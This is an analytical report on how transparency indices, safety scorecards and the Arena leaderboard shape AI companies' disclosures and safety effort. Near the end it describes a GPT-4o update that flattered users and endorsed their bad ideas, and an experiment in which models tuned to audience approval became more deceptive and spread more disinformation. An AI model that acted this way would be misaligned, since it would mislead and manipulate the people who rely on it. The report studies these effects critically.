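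Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The contest model makes this plausible. Anthropic would have needed 20 more points to reach third place, and even Meta was 13 points above the bottom three, so a few more disclosures would have made little difference to the rank of any of the five.

But the companies could have ended up close together without aiming for the middle. The Forum may coordinate what its members disclose, though Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it does. More likely, large developers find the same things easy or hard to disclose. They lose points for withholding information about how they build their models, which they have legal and commercial reasons to guard, and gain points for detailed policies on how people may use them, which they have the staff to write.

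The individual indicators fit this explanation quite well. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. If Anthropic's 46 points and OpenAI's 35 had been spread at random, the two would have matched on about 51. Some similarity is inevitable, since a few indicators are easy for everyone and nearly every company misses others. Still, companies that only wanted a respectable total could have reached it by disclosing different things from one another. Meta is the exception, matching each of the other four on fewer than 70 indicators.

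Meta's history is also a reason to doubt that all five were defending a place in the middle. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and that it published no technical report for its main model, Llama 4. Of the six companies scored in every edition of the index, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. They evidently didn't value their lead enough to keep it, although the change in the indicators accounts for some of the fall.

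Because the scores run from 14 to 95, Stanford HAI concludes in its summary that they depend less on industry-wide incentives than on how much each company chooses to care about transparency. That seems right for the index as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the five large developers are similar. It would help to see what one of them did after falling into the bottom three.

A laggard can stop cooperating with the publisher instead of improving. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for the transparency index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral prepared a report in 2024 and scored 55. In 2025 it did not, and it scored 18 based on the information the researchers could find themselves.

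A laggard can also dispute the standard. When Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in July 2026, it told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose safety controls are up to the businesses that use them (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The objection is partly fair, since a business can add its own safeguards to such a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework, a developer's plan for managing severe risks.

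### Leaders that weakened their pledges

A promise to stop work on a dangerous model is one of the most demanding forms of safety effort, because a pause gives competitors time to catch up. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which held its top four places, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did.

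Anthropic kept first place after replacing its commitment to pause with a weaker one, to consider pausing depending on its competitors. One reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's overall grade was still C+, as in the previous edition, and its B− for safety frameworks was the highest in the group.

That can happen because the pledge to pause was only one part of one of the six domains that make up the institute's overall score. If the change had lowered Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from a B to a B−, its overall score would have fallen by 0.05 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38. To lose first place through safety frameworks alone, its grade in that domain would have had to drop from a B− almost to an F.

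The grade may also have stayed the same because Anthropic improved in other ways. The reviewers praised its commitment to outside audits and its tests of whether models might deceive their developers. A C+ covers a range of scores, so a small decline might not have changed the grade. The index contains no evidence that a comfortable lead caused the companies to weaken their pledges. They had strong commercial reasons to weaken them with or without a ranking.

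The episode does show that a developer can drop an important commitment with little effect on its average. A publisher that considers a commitment essential could make it a pass mark within the grading system, for instance by giving no more than a C to any developer without it. Readers would then see at once when a developer dropped the commitment. The publisher would have to defend its choice, though, because reasonable people disagree about whether a company should promise to pause while its competitors carry on.

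Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He noted that more than half of them had answered its latest survey, compared with little interest at the start. As the publisher, Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and answering a survey is a much smaller step than a pause. At most, the response shows that these companies care how they look.

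### Safeguards that depend on competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, studied the 13 safety frameworks that AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to a model's risk compared with that of competitors' models. Such a clause could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

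Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its safeguards in response to other developers only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. A 2024 revision extended this to cases where another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it would publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt some measures only if others did too. It removed that sentence in September, but still allowed weaker security for models no more capable than others already available.

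Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by pointing to the total risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards on a similar model may protect nobody. They also take money and time, so a company might reasonably prefer to put its effort where it will make a difference.

Williams and colleagues reply that a company would first have to establish three things:

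1. The competitor's model has really crossed the danger threshold.
2. Its safeguards are really weaker.
3. Matching them would not add meaningfully to the total risk.

Developers struggle to judge even their own models, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. The third condition often fails too. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful advice to people in a mental health crisis, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to it. Small concessions can also accumulate. For example, if ten successive changes each reduced a safeguard's remaining effectiveness by 2%, it would lose about 18% of its original effectiveness.

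A published table of test results gives every developer apparent evidence that some competitor has weaker safeguards. Under these clauses, the leaders could use the laggard's low score, which the publisher hoped would embarrass the laggard, as an excuse to relax their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues don't report a case in which a company used a ranking this way, so the risk remains hypothetical.

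A pass mark offers some protection, because a competitor's failure doesn't make anyone else's model safer. A publisher could also explain what its results don't cover. For example, a model that does badly on a test of harmful requests may still have safeguards the test can't detect, such as monitoring of suspicious accounts.

### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

Capability leaderboards show developers how close their competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) argued that this knowledge can make an AI race more dangerous. In the paper's model, each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level.

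In this example, two developers each think losing the race would be as bad as a disaster. Their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 4. Solving the model for different states of knowledge gives these results.

| What each developer knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor its rival's | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 8% |
| Both capabilities | 23% |

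When both capabilities are public, the leader is sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can win by choosing 0.1. So the leader chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader is more than 1 point ahead, it can be completely safe and still win. Publishing capabilities therefore makes close races very dangerous and lopsided races safe, but it raises the average chance of disaster.

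In the contest model, a close race also increases effort, but the effort goes into winning the AI race rather than into safety, which suffers as a result. Close competition could improve safety when developers compete for first place in a safety ranking, but could reduce it when they compete on capability.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, safety slows developers down a great deal compared with the differences between them, and the average chance of disaster is about 67% whether or not developers know each other's capability. Real developers can already test their own models, so a leaderboard adds only knowledge of competitors. In this version of the model, that knowledge does not raise the average chance of disaster.

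Other assumptions make the model bleaker than reality. Developers compete in a single race with one winner and gain nothing from safety except a lower chance of disaster. A real developer can lose customers or face a lawsuit over an unsafe product long before anyone wins. Developers might also prefer a careful competitor's victory to a disaster, and the more strongly they do, the more safety they choose in the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* studies the same question for competing states, whose rivalry may be more intense than that between companies.

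Developers would also know a good deal about one another without leaderboards, because they can try any model a competitor has released. The argument applies more strongly to unreleased models. If a publisher learns from private tests how strong a developer's next model is, revealing it could give competitors a reason to cut corners. Competitors would learn much less about the race from published safety results for a model already on sale.

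## Grading companies on their safety practices

Grading AI companies requires information about their internal practices, which they are free to withhold. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have now published enough editions to show how companies respond over time. They provide strong evidence that companies disclose more when a publisher asks them to, but much weaker evidence that companies work harder on safety.

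### How the transparency index works

The transparency index scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover what happens after its release. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts, and an example of an answer that would earn the point.

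A company earns the point for publishing the information, whatever it shows. IBM, for instance, earned the point by reporting how its model did on a test covering seven kinds of harmful output, and would have earned it even with worse results.

Wan and colleagues spent a year on the 2025 edition. They drafted the indicators between January and March, and outside reviewers then checked them. In late April the team asked the companies to write a report covering every indicator within four weeks, or up to six with an extension. Seven companies did so, and the team wrote the reports for the other six.

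Two members of the team then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. Every company, including those that had not written a report, then had a week to start disputing its draft scores or to supply more information. AI21 Labs's score rose the most at this stage, by 19 points. Finally, the team sent each company its finished report to check, and published the results in December 2025.

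A team that has to search for the evidence itself will miss some of it. Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent look for information on the six companies that had not written reports. The agent found relevant material that the people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material that the people had found on an average of 8. The people also had to check everything the agent found, because some of it only looked relevant. Even with both searches, a company that doesn't write its own report may lose points for information it has published somewhere obscure.

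But the companies that didn't write reports do seem more secretive. Six of the indicators cover things anyone can check, such as whether a company has released its model's weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others averaged 3.5.

### Why the average score rose and fell

The index's average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. The rise mostly reflected greater openness by companies, but much of the fall came from changes to the index.

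The team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, scoring 10 companies the first time and 14 the second. The larger group does not explain the rise in scores, because the six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 36 points in 2023 and more than 52 in 2024.

In 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index team looked for information that was already public. In 2024, it asked companies to write reports, which could include information they had never published. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. There is little doubt that the index caused these disclosures, because companies made them in reports the team had requested.

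Some of the new information was substantial. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Others merely clarified that they had not employed people to create training data, or explained how they enforced their usage policies. New information accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

The 2025 edition is harder to compare with the previous one because Wan and colleagues replaced or revised 91 of the 100 indicators. Five companies that had averaged above 60 in 2024 also left, and the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

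Comparing the same companies in both years removes the effect of those arrivals and departures. The table covers eight of the nine companies that the team scored both times. The score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly.

| Company | Wrote its own report in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Yes | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | Yes | 41 | 39 | −2 |
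| Anthropic | No | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | Yes | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | Yes | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | No | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | | **52.9** | **47.1** | **−5.8** |

These eight companies' scores fell by about 6 points on average, a third of the headline fall of 17. All eight had written their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores. The combined score of the other six, which wrote their own reports in both years, fell from 317 to 313, less than one point per company.

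Scores diverged among the companies that kept cooperating, rather than collapsing across the board. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while Meta and OpenAI lost a combined 43. The new indicators applied to every company, so they can't fully explain why some rose and others fell.

Small changes in a company's score are impossible to interpret because some of the new indicators are stricter and others are more lenient. For example, a company could once earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained into the model. On the other hand, a company that lacks some information because a supplier holds it can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. Amazon may therefore have become slightly less open in 2025, or it may have become more open but been graded on stricter indicators.

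A publisher that revises its indicators could avoid this problem by scoring a few companies on both the old and new lists in the year of the change. The difference between each company's two scores would show how many points the revision added or removed.

### Disclosures that companies did not renew

Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 on questions that had not changed. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the fragments that models divide text into, and estimated the training's energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures. OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of chips it used for training in 2024, but only the type in 2025.

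In all these cases the company had moved on to a newer model. The old information is still public, but it describes a product that matters less every month, so a publisher has to get the company to disclose the same kind of information again for each new model.

Wan and colleagues also obtained a record of what companies refuse to reveal and why. Anthropic described the missing information as proprietary on 27 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, such as that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. These reasons help a publisher tell which indicators might improve with more pressure and which only a law is likely to change.

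The index seems to have led some companies to disclose more about how they protect model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research by Wang and others on 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Of those commitments, the companies had published least about the one to protect model weights, and 11 of the 16 had made nothing public about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of the 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say the index led some of them to do so. The two groups of companies differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Readers also can't tell from a published description whether the protections would stop a determined thief.

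### Scores in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades in the hope of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It graded six companies in its first edition, in November 2024, and published more editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places in that order since July 2025.

The table shows the two most recent sets of scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and which companies answered the institute's survey.

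| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Answered in 2025 | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | No |
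| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower the second time, and the average for the eight fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The changes at the top are too small to mean anything. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, the same drop a company would get if one of five reviewers lowered its grade in one domain by a single step, such as from B to B−. Letter grades can make such changes look bigger than they are. On the July scorecard, OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score had fallen by 0.03.

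The large falls of xAI and DeepSeek need another explanation, and harsher grading may be part of it. In the governance domain, xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.ai all went from D to F, and Alibaba Cloud went from D+ to D−. It is unlikely that all four became worse governed in the same seven months.

By July, two of the eight December reviewers had left the panel and one new reviewer had joined. According to the Future of Life Institute, the July reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with almost no public evidence on governance. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A panel with a different mix of these views could have changed all four grades at once. The institute could test this by comparing the December and July grades from the six reviewers who served on both panels.

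The institute kept all 35 indicators from December and added two, one on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and one on military use of their models.

### Which companies answer the survey

Five companies answered the survey in each of the last two editions, but the group changed between them because Meta began answering and xAI stopped. In its July report, the institute said xAI had failed to respond for the first time since the index began.

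The Future of Life Institute's publicity obscured some of this history. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". This is true only if it means that five had never taken part together, because the institute had already praised OpenAI's answers in July 2025.

The index may have changed Meta's mind about the survey. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete it, and Meta completed the next one. But the July reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which could also explain why it responded. Similarly, xAI may have stopped answering because of its change of ownership, since SpaceX confirmed in February 2026 that it had acquired the company.

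Answering the survey can help a company's grade because the reviewers give credit for practices that the company describes only in its answers, and because taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. The institute publishes the answers in full, so everyone else learns about these practices too.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company can therefore improve its grade by cooperating with the institute that publishes the index or by supporting its campaign. Both may reflect a company's attitude to safety, but a sceptical executive could easily use them to dismiss the whole index.

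Between the two editions, Meta's grade for information sharing, the domain that contains both indicators, rose from D− to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, so outsiders can't work out how much of either change came from the survey.

### Whistleblowing policies

Almost half of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policies, which explain how staff can report dangerous or dishonest behaviour and how the company will protect them if they do. These policies are a useful test of the index's influence because the institute has asked companies in several editions to publish them.

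In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its whistleblowing policy. The index can't have been the reason, because the file name of one copy of the policy is dated October 2024, a month before the first edition came out. Bad press and pressure from OpenAI's own staff are much more likely explanations. By then, the company had been in a public dispute for months over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it and threatened their shares in the company. In June 2024 the dispute led to a campaign for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks.

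The case for influence is stronger with Anthropic. It gave the institute details of its policy for the December 2025 edition and promised to publish a version soon, which it had done by the July 2026 edition. The survey may well have prompted the promise, and breaking it would have made Anthropic look bad because it was public.

But regulators also wanted companies to protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to protect staff who report catastrophic risks and to let them report anonymously. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic has signed, mentions publishing the whistleblowing policy on the company's website as one way to make it available to staff. Anthropic could have published its policy for these reasons alone.

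SB 53's influence is easier to see at Meta. The company told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, and the law uses almost identical language. Meta is probably doing this because of the law, though the survey made the plan public.

In December 2025 the institute advised DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, all near the bottom of the ranking, to adopt and publish a whistleblowing policy. None had published one by July 2026, and the institute repeated its advice.

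A published policy may also be poor, so the institute rates each company's policy on 29 points, using its survey answers as well as public documents. In July 2026 Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0. Google did about as well as the two companies with public policies because it had described its own policy in the survey.

All nine companies scored zero on measuring how well their reporting systems work and on checking whether whistleblowers suffer retaliation after an investigation ends. The institute gives a zero whenever it has no information, so some companies may do these things without disclosing them.

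Meta's conduct shows that a decent policy guarantees little. The company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about her time there, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The reviewers took this into account, and Meta got a D+ for governance.

In its notes for reviewers, the institute suggests a more direct measure. A company should survey its staff anonymously, and at least 70% of respondents should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A publisher could ask every company for that figure each year, and companies would find it much harder to improve by rewriting a document.

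### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Mistral's complaint about the treatment of open-weight models is fair for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, and preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the model. However, the institute counts open weights in a company's favour when it assesses support for outside safety researchers.

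The objection can't explain much of Mistral's result. If the reviewers had given Mistral a C instead of an F for current harms, the domain that covers safety tests and safeguards, its overall score would have risen by at most 0.33, to 0.66. That would have matched xAI's score and still been a failing grade. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher.

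Most of the remaining indicators are unrelated to how a company releases its models. For example, Mistral says it has a whistleblowing policy but has not published it. It also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but had not done so by July 2026.

Chinese companies have a different grievance. Many of the indicators reward companies for making voluntary commitments and publishing their internal policies, which is how American companies usually show that they take safety seriously. In China the government requires developers to register their algorithms, label AI-generated content and assess the security of a service before releasing it. A company that has met these requirements has less reason to make voluntary commitments as well. Some indicators hardly apply to Chinese companies, such as taking part in a reporting scheme set up by the G7, a group of rich democracies.

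Since December 2025 the institute has given its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules alongside the evidence, so that they don't mistake a different regulatory system for indifference to safety. The reviewers have praised the labelling requirement, but they concluded that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected their country's regulations rather than the companies' own initiative.

Whether companies should get credit for complying with the law depends on what the grade is for. A customer wants to know if a safeguard exists, whether or not a law required it, but a publisher that hopes to change companies' behaviour needs to know what they would do without the law. Better scoring also wouldn't fill a gap in the Chinese rules. According to the institute, no binding national rule specifically addresses the severe risks that safety frameworks are meant to cover, so a Chinese company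 without a framework may have no published plan for those risks.

### Scorecards that rely on one another

Several smaller projects grade the same companies. The nonprofit SaferAI rates their published safety frameworks on how well they identify risks, set limits, reduce the risks and assign responsibility for them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess these frameworks in its own index, and SaferAI has shared the evidence it collected. The institute's reviewers decide the grades themselves, but the two assessments are not independent, and an error in the shared evidence could affect a company's results in both.

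AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading developers do to prevent catastrophes. According to the institute's July 2026 report, the site was last updated on September 15, 2025. A sister site, which examines companies' safety claims, was last updated on September 1 of that year. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, but has had to add newer papers itself.

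A scorecard without updates can't put much pressure on developers. AI Lab Watch is no longer updated, so a developer's rating there would stay the same whether it doubled its safety research in 2026 or abandoned it. Updates take a lot of work. The 2025 edition of the transparency index took eight authors a year, including long exchanges with the companies. Someone planning a new index should work out who will pay for the third and fourth editions before launching the first.

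### Evidence of safety effort

Neither index was designed to measure safety effort, and the institute acknowledges that measuring it is difficult. Companies control most of the evidence, so a reviewer often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

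A few of its indicators do concern expensive work. One is whether a company has run a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much an AI model improves people's ability to cause serious harm. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only such trials, on biological risks. It found none at any company in December 2025 or July 2026. Each edition covers only certain flagship models, so a company might have run a trial on another one. Still, these trials did not become more common over a year of grading among the models the institute examined.

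Public praise did not stop Anthropic from dropping another of its practices. In the July 2025 edition, the institute praised the company for not training its models on users' data. In August, Anthropic began training on users' conversations unless they opted out. The change contributed to a lower grade for current harms in December, but the company still ranked first overall.

The best sign of greater effort comes from Meta, which by July 2026 had run more of its own safety tests, commissioned more from outsiders, and published a more detailed safety framework. But Meta's new leadership and approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe could explain these changes as well as the index could, and there is no comparison group to separate the causes.

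Two indicators in the transparency index come closer to measuring effort. One covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release a model, and the other covers how it organises their staff. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer have published an organisation chart for these teams. If developers published the size of their safety teams and those teams' share of computing power every year, readers could see directly whether safety effort was rising.

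## Ranking AI models by test results

Model rankings depend less than company indices on what developers choose to reveal, because outsiders can test any model on the market. But developers can prepare their models for tests they know about. Also, the most popular ranking measures how well models please users, so competing for a high place could draw staff and time away from safety.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

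Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Simply counting wins would favor models that faced weak opponents. Suppose model A wins 64 of its 100 votes against model B, and B wins 64 of 100 against model C. Each result implies a gap of about 100 points. A should therefore be about 200 points ahead of C and win 76% of the votes between them, even if no user has compared the two.

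Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the method makes three assumptions. The votes must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance. If model A is better than B and B is better than C, A must also be better than C. Finally, a chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other.

In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in votes from a new source. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

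### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues argued that Arena broke the first assumption by letting developers choose which scores to publish. They studied two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons themselves from the website, which let them trace many of the anonymous models to their developers.

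Meta tested 27 unreleased variants in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. It tested another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten variants since January, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. According to the published abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

Testing many variants and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits several copies of one model under different code names. The model's true rating is 1,500, but each copy's measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. The table shows what the highest of the copies' scores would be on average.

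| Copies tested | Expected highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,506 |
| 10 | 1,515 |
| 27 | 1,520 |
| 50 | 1,522 |

With 27 copies, the developer gains about 20 points by luck alone. That is slightly more than the 18 points between first and second place in Arena's October 2026 table. A competitor that enters a better model only once could easily rank lower.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not substantially different. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two scores benefits from this random error.

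Meta's variants presumably differed from one another. If their true ratings also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 would score about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead would be luck, and the rest a real advantage with Arena's voters. LMArena defends selecting for the real advantage, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

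The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems far too large. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require about 27 points, which is conceivable, since two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 38 points apart. But much of such a gain would reflect real differences in quality between the variants.

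LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Even 11 points would have mattered in October 2026, when only six points separated second place from sixth.

Singh and colleagues aren't neutral either. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere competes with the companies they criticised. The authors disclosed this. LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

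### Tuning a model for Arena's voters

A developer can also train a model to win votes. The version of Llama 4 that reached second place was not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd.

Meta built and tested a special model for volunteers who paid it nothing, which shows how strongly a developer can respond to a ranking. This was gaming if the ranking is meant to help buyers identify the better product, because they could not get the model that had earned the score.

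Developers that appear often on Arena also collect more of the data they need for such training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% in total. LMArena objected that an earlier version of the figures left out open-weight models such as Llama, and it put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The paper now counts open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and their shares add up to 38.6%, which is 2.3 percentage points below LMArena's figure.

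To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little to improve the model's results on the other tasks they tried.

LMArena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how real people would vote. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its scores had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in ordinary ways, and it might not hold for one trained on Arena data. The experiment makes it plausible that such data helps a model on Arena, but doesn't show by how much.

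### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time. Arena did neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants in private, if capacity allows, and withdraw them. The policy now states this openly and applies to all developers.

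Arena does more to protect the published score. If it collected votes before a model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In the example of 27 identical copies, suppose the winning copy gained 20 points by luck from 1,200 votes. After another 3,600 ordinary votes, that advantage would shrink to about 5 points. If Arena discarded the early votes, the advantage would disappear at once. Arena discarded early votes for one of Anthropic's models on several leaderboards in July 2026.

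A developer that wants a model listed before public release must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. Arena also began publishing a list of retired models after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters.

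None of these rules stops a developer from training its public model to please voters. Arena shares conversations with developers to help them improve their unreleased models. The Decoder reported that Arena considers it good if testing helps models satisfy millions of people, but whether it is good depends on what people vote for.

### Whether capability rankings lower safety effort

Developers might rush a release to reach first place, or move staff and computing power from safety to whatever wins votes. First place in Arena's table has sometimes changed hands within days. Google took it on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues think that a developer could hardly retake first place so quickly without testing several variants at once. The dates suggest that developers watch the table closely, but they aren't enough to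 show whether anyone cut a safety test short.

Competition for votes could also make the models less safe. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained them on what an audience simulated by another AI system preferred. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the models to stick to the truth.

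The percentages are increases over the untrained models' rates, so behaviour with a large increase can still be fairly rare. Real audiences may also punish lies that a simulated audience doesn't notice. The experiment involved competition without a leaderboard, but Arena's voters also choose the answer they prefer and may not check whether it is true.

Something similar happened to a real product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

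The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI blamed user ratings in its own product and didn't mention a public ranking. Still, if users in a trial preferred the flattering model, Arena's voters might well have preferred it too.

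The evidence on time and staff comes from the press. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from several months, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. We can't tell from the number of days alone whether faster testing reflects less safety effort or better tools.

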